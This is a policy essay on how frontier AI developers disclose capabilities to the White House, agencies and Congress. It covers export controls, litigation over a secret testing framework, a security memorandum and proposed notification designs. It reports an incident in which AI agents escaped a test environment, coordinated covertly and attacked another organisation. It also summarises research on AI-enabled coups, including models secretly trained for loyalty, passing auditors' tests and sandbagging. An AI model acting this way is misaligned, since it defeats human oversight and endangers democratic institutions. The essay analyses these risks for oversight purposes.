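The adviser's deputies in the hypothetical would find this route harder because the National Security Council's staff is not an intelligence agency and the White House has no inspector general. The deputies could still talk to a member of Congress or a reporter. In November, unnamed sources told reporters about CAISSI's informal reporting line to the White House, and PBS News was among the outlets that carried the story (*Staff at U.S. center for AI safety*, 2026).

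California's SB 53 protects certain employees of AI developers who report serious dangers or violations of the act to the state's attorney general or a federal authority. It mainly covers people whose job is to assess or manage the most serious safety risks. An engineer on the research team who thought Congress should know about a model, but did not think it was dangerous, would have little protection under the act.

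Accidents can also expose a secret that nobody suspected. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face. Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026) notes that OpenAI published a 37-page technical report on the incident within about six weeks. METR and Redwood Research, outside groups that OpenAI had invited to investigate, published their own analysis the same day. They found that roughly 1,200 AI agents had coordinated on an unauthorised message board and that about 700 had joined the attack. Legislators could therefore read more about this incident than about any test the government had run on OpenAI's models. But the incident became public partly because the agents had attacked another organisation's servers. A model that helps its developer do research may never cause an accident that outsiders notice.

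### The June directive and nine questions

Members of Congress could notice the Commerce Department's export directive of 12 June without a tip, because Anthropic turned off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone within hours. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time.

For the next eighteen days, Commerce and Anthropic negotiated in private, until the department lifted all the controls on 30 June. Forlini (2026) reported that the government had worked with the company to strengthen security before the models returned. By late July, OpenAI and Google had also involved the government before releasing new models.

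Customers affected by the restrictions had an injury they could take to court. The company Legion LegalTech sued the government on 23 June, according to a brief that Protect Democracy filed in its own lawsuit. Commerce withdrew the controls a week later, which let the government argue that a judge had nothing left to decide. Courts sometimes hear such cases anyway if the government could easily repeat what it did, but a short restriction is still hard to challenge.

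On 3 August Democratic senators Adam Schiff, Kirsten Gillibrand, Mark Warner, Christopher Coons and Mark Kelly wrote to six senior officials, including Rubio, Lutnick and Wiles (Office of Senator Schiff, 2026). They complained that Commerce had cited an undisclosed security concern, which the administration later described as a narrow jailbreak finding, and asked for an unclassified reply within 30 days, with a classified annex if necessary.

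Their nine questions covered:

1. the process and standards for deciding that a model is a security risk;
2. the legal authority for restricting models, including for foreign nationals inside the United States;
3. which agencies and officials make the decisions;
4. whether outside experts can take part in the testing;
5. how a company can respond or appeal;
6. the criteria for imposing, narrowing or lifting restrictions;
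7. the legal basis for asking companies to change their models, and how officials record those requests;
8. how the administration will avoid cutting off legitimate users;
9. whether the restrictions are pushing customers towards Chinese models.

The seventh question bears most directly on the private negotiations. It covers changes that officials request "formally or informally", including when they mention export controls as the alternative. Congress could learn from an answer what Anthropic agreed to in June and whether officials made similar requests of OpenAI.

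None of the nine questions covers what developers have told officials about unreleased models. This is understandable, since the senators were responding to a public restriction. But the administration could answer all nine fully and honestly without mentioning the hypothetical model.

Warner's signature is the most interesting because he is vice chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, according to Office of Senator Warner's *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026), and therefore one of the Gang of Eight. Outsiders can't tell whether he signed because the executive hadn't told even him how it made these decisions, or because he knew a good deal and wanted answers that he could discuss in public, as Wyden did in 2013.

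The senators argued that because Congress had delegated the power over exports, the executive had to keep it "fully apprised" of how it used that power. The principle is sensible, but the letter cited no law that creates such a duty. The senators might have done better to rely on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which requires Commerce to give information it has obtained under the act to a committee with jurisdiction over exports if the chairman or the senior minority member asks. In the Senate that is the Banking Committee, so Warren, as its senior minority member, could have requested the June papers without the chairman's help. The committee would have had to keep confidential material to itself unless it decided that secrecy was against the national interest.

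The five senators appear to have received no public reply. On 24 September Todd Young, an Indiana senator from the president's Republican Party, called for more oversight and warned that AI-enabled attacks could hit hospitals and electric grids, as Gold reported in *Republican presses White House for more AI oversight* (2026). Two weeks later two Democratic senators asked how much industry had influenced the testing framework, which the White House still had not released, according to Gold's *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework* (2026).

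Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 27 other advocacy groups had made the same demand on 9 September, in a letter asking Trump to publish the framework. They accepted that he might have to withhold some parts for security or confidentiality, but wanted its standards, requirements and structure made public. They argued that Congress needed to see the framework while working on AI legislation. The signatories ranged from Public Citizen on the left to Americans for Prosperity on the right, so the letter was hard to dismiss as partisan. They sent copies to the leaders of both parties in each house, who make up half of the Gang of Eight. The president was not legally required to reply.

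### Protect Democracy's lawsuit

Protect Democracy's formal request for records put the government under a legal obligation. On 7 August it asked two White House offices, the Commerce Department's export-control bureau and the Treasury for the framework, the legal authority for it and the names of participating companies. It also asked about Gold Eagle, the clearinghouse for software flaws. The National Cyber Director's office replied that it would need more than 20 days because of limited resources. Protect Democracy sued all four on 1 September.

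The complaint argued that Congress couldn't oversee a programme whose terms it had not seen and that courts "cannot review action they cannot identify". The second claim is stronger, because a congressional committee could subpoena the framework if its majority wanted to. The senators lacked that majority. Josh Becker, a California state senator, had no access to a congressional subpoena. Protect Democracy's *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026) lists the declaration he filed in support of the lawsuit.

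Protect Democracy asked the judge to order the agencies to act by the end of September, and its brief listed earlier cases in which judges had set deadlines. A deadline can make an agency process records faster without making it disclose any, and the results of those cases were mixed. In 2019 a court ordered the State Department to process records about Ukraine during the impeachment inquiry, and the department released about 100 pages within a month. In 2006 a court ordered the Justice Department to quickly process records about the legal basis for the NSA's surveillance programme, but the public waited until 2014 to read much of the most important opinion.

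In September the government released 132 pages, almost entirely redacted. Marcus found that they did reveal that science adviser Kratsios and Ethan Klein, the government's chief technology officer, had taken part in the discussions. Protect Democracy then reached an agreement with the government and narrowed its request. On 30 October the National Cyber Director's office, replying for all four agencies, withheld everything it had found under the narrowed request. The Information noted that the refusal came despite the September agreement.

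The refusal came with an index, which agencies prepare in such lawsuits so that a judge can assess their reasons. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) summarised what it listed:

| Withheld records | Pages | Grounds for withholding |
|---|---|---|
| The framework, dated 31 July | 7 | National security, the 2015 cyber-threat sharing law, internal deliberations |
| A draft executive order on AI security, dated 24 May | 7 | Internal deliberations and legal advice |
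| 28 messages to AI companies naming "trusted partners", dated 25 June to 17 September | 46 | National security, the 2015 law, confidential business information |

The national-security claim is surprising because that exemption covers only properly classified records, and in August a White House official apparently described the framework as unclassified. The official may have been speaking imprecisely, only part of the document may be secret, or officials may have classified it later. Officials can classify a record after someone has requested it, but a senior official has to take personal responsibility for the decision. A judge could ask which explanation is correct.

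Outsiders learned something from the index even without the documents. The much-disputed framework is only seven pages long. Officials began naming trusted partners more than a month before finishing it, so they were deciding who could have early access while the rules were still in draft. The government says the names come from confidential customer lists that companies had submitted, so a congressional committee could ask the companies for those lists.

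By early November, Bot Mutiny had found no ruling on whether the exemptions were valid, and none appears to have followed by early December. The framework had been in use for four months by then.

The lawsuit also showed that the administration needs Congress to renew the protections in the 2015 law, which Gold Eagle relies on. Members could make renewal this December conditional on seeing the framework. Rand Paul, the Republican who chairs the Senate committee responsible for the law, has already refused to let a renewal advance without policy changes he wants, though Protect Democracy described those changes as unrelated. Another senator could try the same tactic to get the seven pages from the White House.

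## What a faction could do with exclusive knowledge of advanced AI

Suppose the faction consists of the adviser in the hypothetical and two deputies, and nobody else in government knows what the chief executive told him in that half-hour. The adviser has been told what the model can do but has no access to it. He can act on that information while the senator is still asking about a testing framework.

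### What knowledge alone is worth

The faction gains time to prepare. If the public will hear about the model in a year, its members have a year to draft orders for the president to sign on the day of the announcement. They could get an ally appointed to run the Commerce Department's testing centre before anyone else sees why the job matters. They could also request money for data centres under a dull budget heading, as the War Department did when it funded the Manhattan Project under "Expediting Production".

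The faction would also have a head start in writing the rules. Suppose officials are discussing which models developers should submit for testing, and an adviser from the faction proposes an exemption for models that a company uses only internally. His colleagues take this for a technicality that spares companies some paperwork because they don't know, as he does, that it would exempt the most capable model in the country.

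Knowledge of the model also gives the adviser some bargaining power over the company. After the June export controls, Insurance Journal (2026) described a government willing to use "extraordinary powers" to make AI developers do what it wanted about security threats. The adviser could hint that Commerce might look into the company's foreign employees unless his staff get a login. But the threat is awkward to carry out, because an export order would reveal the model to Commerce and perhaps to the public. Anthropic's customers noticed the June order within hours. The adviser therefore has leverage only while he and the company both want to keep the secret, and the chief executive can end it by telling a senator about the model.

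### What access to the model adds

The fullest account of what a small group could do with access to advanced AI is *AI-Enabled Coups*, which Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar published in April 2025 through Forethought, a research institute. It considers systems that are better than the top human experts at skills such as strategy, persuasion, hacking and weapons design. Existing models are much better at some of these than others.

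Hacking is the best-documented possibility. *How should we update on AI-enabled coups post-Mythos*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports that Britain's AI Security Institute found Mythos could carry out multi-stage cyberattacks. The post argues that such a model reduces the number of people needed to disrupt a country's computer systems at a critical moment. A faction of three could attempt something that would previously have taken a team of specialists, any of whom might have talked.

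The evidence on persuasion is thinner. In the podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (AXRP, 2025), Davidson recalled an experiment in which AI wrote comments on a Reddit forum for people who want their views challenged. As he remembered it, the comments ranked close to the top percentile for persuasiveness. The researchers had let the AI pose as a human, against the forum's rules, and the interviewer, Daniel Filan, did not expect them to publish. Even if Davidson remembered the result correctly, it would not establish that AI could win an election, which is much harder than winning over a stranger in one exchange.

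Davidson expected AI to become good at planning for a power struggle later than at coding or mathematics. A computer can quickly check whether a program works, so developers can train a model on millions of examples, but nobody can quickly check whether a plan to outmanoeuvre a legislature would work.

Automated staff could make the biggest difference. Davidson and his co-authors estimated that if AI systems needed no more computing than a human brain by 2030, a leading company could run one to ten billion copies, each working about five times as many hours as a person. An adviser with an ordinary login could run only a tiny fraction of that number, because the company sets the limit. But even a few hundred copies would let him do without some of the people who might object. In 2004, objections and threatened resignations at the Justice Department helped change President Bush's mind about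 the NSA's surveillance programme. A faction with advanced AI could have had a model, rather than department staff, write and review the legal opinions. It would still have needed the Attorney General's signature, and the developer might have trained the model to raise the same objections, but fewer people would have been in a position to resign.

### From exclusive access to loyal machines

*AI-Enabled Coups* covers two kinds of coup. In a military coup, officers take power by force or the threat of force. Military coups have been common, with more than 200 succeeding between 1950 and 2010, but they are very rare in established democracies. In an executive coup, a leader who already holds office removes the limits on his power one by one, for example by filling the courts with supporters. Davidson's main example is Venezuela, which was a fairly healthy democracy for decades.

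Coup plotters often need only a small part of the army. Davidson, drawing on the political scientist Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*, explained that soldiers mostly want to avoid fighting one another and to end up on the winning side. A general who seizes the radio station and announces that the army supports him may succeed even if most soldiers dislike him, as long as each believes the others have accepted him. He still has to persuade some people to help, and the rest must choose not to resist.

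Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar think AI could remove much of this dependence on people. They describe three risk factors. A few people could have exclusive access to the most useful abilities. AI systems in the government and the armed forces could be openly loyal to one leader. The systems could also be secretly loyal to someone while appearing to serve the institution that uses them. Exclusive access makes both kinds of loyalty easier to arrange.

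For a president and his staff, who would probably aim for open loyalty, the steps might be these:

1. The group has a much better model than the legislators, judges and officials who might resist it.
2. It asks the model how to get the armed forces to adopt AI systems that put the president's orders first. The model might recommend presenting this as ordinary military discipline, since the president is commander-in-chief, and acting during a crisis, when nobody has time for a long review.
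3. It has the model check whether those systems would obey an unlawful order. Plotters can't safely put this question to human soldiers.
4. The armed forces replace enough people with these systems that the refusal of those who remain no longer stops the president.

A company's chief executive has no authority over soldiers, so he would have to hide the loyalty:

1. He has sole use of a model that can do AI research, so he doesn't need engineers who might notice what he is doing.
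2. He orders it to train the next model to serve him secretly and to pass the tests that auditors are likely to use.
3. The auditors miss the loyalty because they have weaker models and see less of the training data.
4. Each model builds the same loyalty into its successor, and eventually the armed forces buy systems that one of them designed.

A secretly loyal model could also do deliberately poor work for everyone else, which would leave the chief executive with the only good one.

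The model in the hypothetical would suit the second route well, since it is best at AI research. The adviser is better placed for the first because he can reach the president and the Pentagon. The two men could try both routes if they worked together, but each would have reason to worry about whom the machines really obeyed.

Exclusive knowledge matters at each stage because people who don't know about the model can't ask for equal access to it or ask whether it helped write the president's proposal. Davidson and his co-authors noted in 2025 that no rule required companies to tell the public what their internal models could do. California's SB 53 has since required some confidential reports on internal use.

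This argument is based on how AI could enable a coup and on the history of ordinary coups, since nobody has observed an AI-enabled coup or a serious attempt at one. Researchers have trained models to hide a goal until a particular signal appears, so a crude form of secret loyalty is technically possible, but they thought such deception was still basic and easy to discover.

Davidson was also cautious about exclusive access, the part of the argument most relevant to selective disclosure. When Filan asked whether it would be enough for a coup without loyal systems, Davidson said that was "a lot less clear". He thought openly loyal systems might be enough without exclusive access, because a president could see the advantage of an army that always obeys him without a brilliant adviser's help. In that case, exclusive access would make a coup easier but might not be essential.

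He put the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States at about 10% and called the number "very made up". He reasoned roughly that a coup needs a couple of unlikely steps, each with perhaps a 40% chance, which multiply to 16%. He then wondered whether the total should be higher, because either a company or a president might try.

In *Situational Awareness* (2024), former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted a government-led project with a few hundred researchers in a secure location. He thought Congress would probably have to be involved, because of the cost and to provide checks and balances. In the scenario *AI 2027* (2025), by Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors, only a small group at the company, a few dozen US officials and Chinese spies at first know one model's full abilities. The public learns about a later, more dangerous model from a leak. Kokotajlo, who also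 used to work at OpenAI, argued against this kind of secrecy in *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025). He thought it would leave too few experts working on whether the system was under control, and would concentrate power in the company's leaders and perhaps the president. He had once worried that announcing progress would make rivals race harder, but came to think that they would race anyway and that China would find out even if the project were secret, as the Soviet Union did with the Manhattan Project.

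### Who got early access in July 2026

On 17 July 2026 CNBC reported, citing two unnamed sources, that the Trump administration had begun to dictate which companies and other organisations could use the newest models (reproduced in ChinaTechNews, *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026). One source said the government would have to explicitly approve the partners in future early releases. Until then Anthropic and OpenAI had chosen their own partners, through programmes called Project Glasswing and Daybreak.

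A White House official denied this, telling CNBC that the government does not approve releases and that decisions on their timing and scope "rest entirely with the companies". The evidence mostly favours CNBC's account. In June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, which its chief executive, Sam Altman, called "bad news". The index from Protect Democracy's lawsuit also showed that officials had been naming trusted partners since late June. But the government may have influenced releases without having the power to veto them. In a statement quoted by the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, OpenAI described its partners as companies "whose participation has been shared with the government", which could mean only that it had sent officials a list. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* concluded that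 the government now had "de facto distribution authority" over frontier AI, a somewhat stronger claim than two anonymous sources can support.

These reports are relevant to the first step of the coup argument, because a group that decides who else can use a model can keep it from its opponents and could also reward its friends with access. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* described membership of the trusted-partner programme as possibly one of the most sought-after in corporate America, and companies that don't know the criteria have a reason to stay on good terms with the people who apply them. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, described such decisions as quietly moving out of open politics.

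But none of the reports shows officials keeping a model for themselves or refusing a company because of its politics. The restriction on GPT-5.6 was also short, since the administration agreed to a broad launch by 8 July. And the president's allies did not act as one faction. According to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026), his former AI adviser David Sacks publicly warned that the United States would depart from its pro-innovation strategy "at our peril".

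Access was not necessarily in safer hands when Anthropic chose its partners. The post on Mythos, written during that period, objected that a private company was deciding which infrastructure deserved protection and whom to trust, without agreed criteria or democratic accountability. The White House at least answers to voters, but it can also order an agency to investigate a company that complains, which Anthropic couldn't do.

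### Memorandum 11

On 5 June 2026, three days after signing the order on testing, Trump signed a memorandum on AI for the armed forces and intelligence agencies. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) directs them to make the most advanced models "broadly available to national security professionals without delay". It gives them 120 days to revise their purchasing to close the gap between what the public can use and what their staff can use.

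This seems different from the exclusive access that Davidson and his co-authors fear. Security staff appear to be behind the public, because buying software for the government is slow. The models are for a very large workforce rather than three people in the White House, and they are to come from several suppliers. *AI-Enabled Coups* itself recommends using several suppliers for military AI, so that no one company's hidden loyalties can affect the whole force.

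A more important clause requires agencies to ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can disable an AI system their staff depend on, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. This is reasonable, since soldiers could die if a supplier switched off a system during an operation. But a company's ability to cut off access is also one of the few checks that people outside the government have on officials who misuse a model. Under such a contract, a developer that discovered misuse could complain or refuse to renew, but might not be able to stop it immediately.

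As far as the law permits, agencies must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. Agency heads can grant exceptions for up to a year, but must report each one in writing to the president's science and national security advisers. The adviser in the hypothetical would therefore learn which companies had fallen out with the Pentagon and which agencies still needed them. The memorandum doesn't require anyone to send these reports to Congress.

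Trump also required the systems to be "steerable" and "controllable" and to operate lawfully, and he barred agencies from using them for censorship or unlawful surveillance. The public text does not specify what a system should do if the president gives an order that its developer trained it to regard as illegal. The Pentagon's update to its directive on autonomous weapons or a classified annex, both due within 90 days, might address this.

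Critics disagreed about what the memorandum changes. The privacy group EPIC said in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that it only "pays lip service" to civil liberties. Nguyen and Horowitz, in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*, stressed how much the security agencies depend on technology they don't own and couldn't replicate. Both descriptions could be right. Because the government published the memorandum, Congress could at least react to it, and The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster* linked it to Senator Warren's call for hearings.

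### Objections and replies

A faction with exclusive access to an advanced model could lose its advantage before it finished planning, because rival developers may be close behind. About a month after Anthropic announced Mythos, Axios reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched its capabilities. On the day CNBC published its story about early access, the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which had largely caught up with Fable and GPT-5.6.

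This objection is fairly convincing for the models of 2026, but comparisons of released models reveal little about the ones that companies use internally. Davidson and his co-authors also expect progress to accelerate once AI can do AI research, so a lead of a few months could become a very large difference in ability. And a rival company's model helps the senator only if she can use it. The public versions usually have safeguards against hacking, while the faction might have a version without them.

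A plotter can use the Pentagon's force only if enough of its very large staff cooperate, and automation could remove that condition. This is a problem for another objection, that the security agencies don't need AI to overpower a legislature. On this view, the Pentagon already has the soldiers and weapons, and the NSA already has the hackers, so if they haven't staged a coup so far, better software may not lead them to attempt one.

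Those people might well refuse unlawful orders. American officers swear to support the Constitution and expect their colleagues to take the oath seriously. The threatened resignations of 2004 suggest that civilian officials might refuse too. But most people who helped with SHAMROCK saw only a small part of the operation and had little reason to refuse.

Davidson suggested that a coup might succeed if 10% of military AI systems were secretly loyal to the plotter and the other 90%, though honest, did nothing during a constitutional crisis. But he expected armed forces to use hundreds of different AI systems in complicated combinations and to inspect them for foreign sabotage. He was unsure whether anyone could build the same hidden loyalty into all of them. While human soldiers still do most of the military's work, their likely refusal to take part is a good reason to doubt that such a coup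 is close.

Telling Congress does not necessarily solve the problem either, because a legislature's majority can also be a faction. If the president's party controls both houses and the company briefs only its leaders, they can use the news much as the adviser would. They could also write an exemption into law, which he can't. Davidson and his co-authors therefore recommend telling several legislators from every major party. A warning about factions could itself strengthen one. A reader commenting on the Alignment Forum's version, *AI-enabled coups*, suggested, without predicting it, that leaders who believe in the danger might put their own allies in charge of AI companies so that any coup would at least be by their side.

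Finally, defence may require some exclusivity. If Anthropic and OpenAI had told everyone about the cryptographic weaknesses before anyone could fix them, criminals would have learned of them too. *AI-Enabled Coups* accepts this and proposes giving powerful hacking abilities first to the people who protect critical systems, while several parties monitor their use. It would restrict military abilities for longer, but would usually share abilities in strategy widely, because these are less useful to a terrorist and more useful to someone trying to outmanoeuvre a legislature.

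The adviser could therefore give a decent reason for not revealing exactly how the model broke into the nine bank networks. He would find it much harder to justify hiding the model's existence from Congress, or being the only politician whose staff could use it for advice.

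## Ways to inform several branches without publishing

The public doesn't need to know how a model breaks into banks, but it has an interest in who decides to keep that secret. In *Democratic Secrecy* (1999), the Harvard political theorist Dennis Thompson argued that officials may keep a policy secret only if the decision to do so is itself open to public debate. Drivers can argue about whether police should use unmarked cars, for example, without knowing where the cars are.

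By this standard, the NSA could keep its tests of frontier models secret if Congress openly debated and passed a law allowing it. The White House's testing framework does less well, because people can debate whether the White House should publish it, but officials have given few reasons for keeping it secret. The half-hour meeting in the hypothetical fails completely, because the public doesn't suspect there is a secret to debate.

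Pozen objected to deep secrets partly because they lead to bad decisions. A few like-minded officials can talk themselves into a mistake that an outsider would have spotted. Deep secrets also leave citizens unable to object to what officials do in their name. But he did not think every deep secret was wrong, and shallow secrets have a drawback too, since people speculate about what officials are withholding.

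Rahul Sagar, another political theorist, doubted that legislatures and courts could oversee secrecy well. In *Secrets and Leaks* (2013), he argued that judges lack the expertise to second-guess officials on national security and usually defer to them. Legislators can learn more, but they have to discuss it in secret, so the public can't tell whether they are questioning the executive or protecting it. He thought that leaks, despite their faults, were often a more effective check. The seven legislators who promised to help hide the atomic bomb fit his argument. A law that passed Thompson's test could require officials to tell a committee about a model, but voters still couldn't see what the committee did with the information.

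Classification hides what security agencies do. AI adds a further difficulty, which the law professor Ashley Deeks described in *The Double Black Box* (2025), because even people with clearance may find it hard to explain why a system produced a particular answer. A senator could be fully briefed on a system that selects military targets and still not learn why it picked one building over another. Deeks has suggested regulating the riskiest uses somewhat like covert action, with presidential approval and notice to Congress. Her main concern is how governments use AI, so it applies to the adviser only once he has access to the model.

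### Six designs

The table compares six ways to share capability information beyond one office. The last column lists people who could stop the information from reaching the others.

| Design | Who learns | When | Who could block it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous notice | An agency and the committees that oversee it | The same day | The company, by not sending the notice |
| Standing joint committee with cleared technical staff | Members of both parties and houses, and their engineers | Continuously, if agencies comply | Agencies, by disputing what they owe it; the committee's own majority |
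| Inspector general | An independent investigator, then Congress | After a complaint or an audit | The agency head, by delaying; the president, by dismissing the inspector |
| Outside evaluator reporting to both branches | The evaluator, an agency and a committee | When testing ends | The company, by limiting access or redacting |
| Dated record under seal | A custodian at first, then whoever opens it | On a fixed date or at a committee's request | The company, by leaving things out; the custodian |
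| Public notice that a model crossed a threshold | Everyone, without technical detail | Soon after the test | The company, if it judges its own results |

Notifying the agency and the committee at the same time works best if both get the same document. Otherwise the company could give the agency a frank account and the committee a bland one. The adviser couldn't block the notice, because it wouldn't pass through his office.

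A joint committee with its own engineers would address Senator Rockefeller's complaint that he had nobody to consult about the surveillance programme. Congress created a joint committee for atomic energy in 1946 but abolished it in 1977, after critics said it was too close to the industry it oversaw. Rotating the members and staff might reduce this risk, though the committee would lose some experience.

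Congress could use inspectors general without creating a new institution. But the president can dismiss them, as President Trump did in April 2020 with Michael Atkinson, who had alerted Congress to the Ukraine complaint. An inspector general also wouldn't cover the adviser unless Congress created one for the White House.

### The half-hour meeting under two of the designs

A law could require any developer that briefs a federal official on an unreleased model to send the same two-page notice that day to the senior member from each party on both intelligence committees. If a company's chief executive briefed an adviser on Monday morning, four legislators would know by that evening that the model could do most AI research, that the company planned to start training a successor the next month, and that the adviser had been told.

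This would remove much of the adviser's advantage from being the only one who knew. If he later proposed exempting internal models from testing, at least four people in Congress would see which company benefited. A committee engineer could ask how well defended the ten practice networks were. The adviser could still go to the president first, and Commerce could still act the next day, because nobody would have to wait for the committees' approval.

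The weakness is that this relies on the chief executive's honesty. He might call the meeting a courtesy visit and send the committees nothing. Requiring White House staff to report such briefings to the committees as well could expose this, because one report without the other would show that somebody had failed to comply. The chief executive and the adviser could still agree to stay silent, but both would then be breaking the law.

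The company could instead create a sealed record. After the meeting, it would write a memo setting out the test results, the plans for the successor model and what the chief executive told the adviser. It would give the memo to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, to open in six months or whenever an intelligence committee asks.

The company can also prove later that nobody has rewritten the memo. It adds a long random number to the text and runs the result through a hash function, a calculation that turns any document into a short fingerprint (64 characters with the common function SHA-256). Changing one comma in the memo produces a completely different fingerprint. The company publishes only the fingerprint. When GAO opens the memo, anyone can repeat the calculation and compare the results. The random number stops outsiders from testing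 guesses about the text against the fingerprint.

The fingerprint proves the memo's age but not its accuracy. A company could also deposit five memos with different stories and later point to the most flattering one, so GAO would have to number the memos and open them all. GAO should also keep a paper copy, since nobody has publicly identified which cryptographic standards the December discoveries affect.

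The sealed record would do little to stop the adviser and his deputies from drafting orders and placing allies during those six months. It would mainly make it harder for them to deny afterwards what they had known, which might make a cautious adviser behave better. The published fingerprint would also make the secret slightly less well hidden, because a senator could see that the company had deposited something that week and ask GAO what it was. Simultaneous notice is clearly better for preventing misuse, but a sealed record is easier to start because a company can make one without waiting for a law.

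### What an outside evaluator can pass on

In November 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported on almost exactly the ability that matters in the hypothetical. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* drew on internal company data. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and thought most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative because it might help other developers move faster.

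METR still gave the public an estimate and a likely cause, and disclosed that important evidence was missing. In a separate review, it also said that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration. An evaluator is much more valuable if it can publicly contradict the company. But METR couldn't give readers the means to check its judgment, so they have to take its estimate of "about twice as fast" largely on trust.

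The redacted version is far more useful to a senator than the general fact sheet that misled GPDel in Switzerland, because it names the company and the ability. She could ask Anthropic for the missing pages, and the company's reason for withholding them barely applies to a committee that has secure rooms and no plans to train a model. She would have to ask separately which officials Anthropic had briefed, since the public version wouldn't list them.

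The same problem arises in OpenAI's blueprint for federal law, published in early June 2026, which would have developers publish reports on severe risks with "appropriate redactions" for security and trade secrets. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), a line-by-line review of the blueprint for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, objects that the developer would both write the report and decide what to leave out, under headings broad enough to cover almost anything. The annual audit wouldn't fix this, because the auditor would check whether the company had followed its own rules, not whether its report was complete. Khan proposes that someone rule on disputed redactions and that developers file an unredacted copy confidentially with a regulator. Filing a second copy with a congressional committee would make this a form of simultaneous notice.

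Anthropic also provided an example of the last design in the table. In a securities filing on 10 November, it announced that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. The announcement revealed no methods, and any legislator could read it. But Anthropic had written the threshold and decided when it applied. It said it had relied on its expectations "rather than on what we have observed from current models", and outsiders can hardly test those expectations.

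### Duties that Congress might put on developers

OpenAI's blueprint would require the Commerce Department's testing centre to evaluate frontier models before release. But the centre could not block a release, and a developer could go ahead if the centre missed its deadline. Khan concluded that the requirement would be only as strong as the centre's staffing. Anthropic's proposal, published eight days later, would let the government block or reverse the release of a model that failed its tests.

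A test before release would miss the hypothetical model if the company kept it for its own research. OpenAI's blueprint partly covers this gap by asking developers to report progress towards recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that speeds up AI development. But as Khan pointed out, there is no agreed way to measure this progress, and the blueprint leaves the testing centre to invent one with the companies.

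On 4 June Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. It called for audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). It would also have overridden state laws on AI development for three years. House Democrats rejected it within hours, and Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) cited a safety group that thought it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. If the override suspended the reports required by California's SB 53 before a federal system was ready to replace them, fewer government offices could hear from developers.

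In July the two sponsors tried again with a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act. Baeza Garcia (2026), in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, described it as a stand-alone measure drawn from the earlier draft. It would require independent audits, incident reports and continuing assessments of catastrophic risk, with duties that depend on the developer's size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Its effect on selective disclosure would depend largely on who receives the reports, because sending them only to the Commerce Department would create another channel that bypasses Congress.

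After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, wanted to add rules on containing models to the FRONTIER Act and pressed for a committee vote in September (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). Eleven AI bills had cleared committees over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Any bill that hasn't passed when this Congress ends in early January has to start again.

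### Duties on the agencies that already know

Congress has made more progress with rules for its own agencies, because it can attach such rules to the defence bill it passes every year.

The most relevant provision is section 705 of the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). Every 180 days, the director of national intelligence would have to send both intelligence committees a classified report on any novel use of AI that an intelligence agency was considering for the following year. Each report would describe the risks, the tests already done and the tests still needed. If the NSA planned to use the hypothetical model against foreign networks, the committees would hear about it within about six months, and usually before the NSA started. But like the existing reporting laws, section 705 wouldn't cover the half-hour meeting.

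Section 709 comes closer to simultaneous notice because it would require the director to send a risk assessment to both the president and the intelligence committees at least 90 days before Commerce licensed the export of American model weights. Section 710 would have the NSA brief the committees on how many software flaws AI systems are finding and whether this changes the case for disclosing them.

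Section 701 might make disclosure to Congress harder. It would set up a three-year trial in which the NSA shares intelligence about foreign threats with AI developers. A company could pass this intelligence only to intelligence agencies and to other companies that supply AI to the security agencies, unless the NSA director authorised wider sharing. The section makes no exception for Congress. On a plain reading, a chief executive who learned from the NSA that foreign spies were copying his model could not tell a senator without the director's permission.

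The Senate committee approved this bill in May. On 8 December the House Armed Services Committee released the final version of the annual defence bill (Smith, 2026, *HASC Releases Final FY2027 NDAA*). That text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), includes an intelligence act as one of its nine divisions. Negotiators often rewrite or drop what a committee proposed, so the May bill is better evidence of what senators wanted than of what Congress will enact. At its release, the final version still needed votes in both houses and the president's signature.

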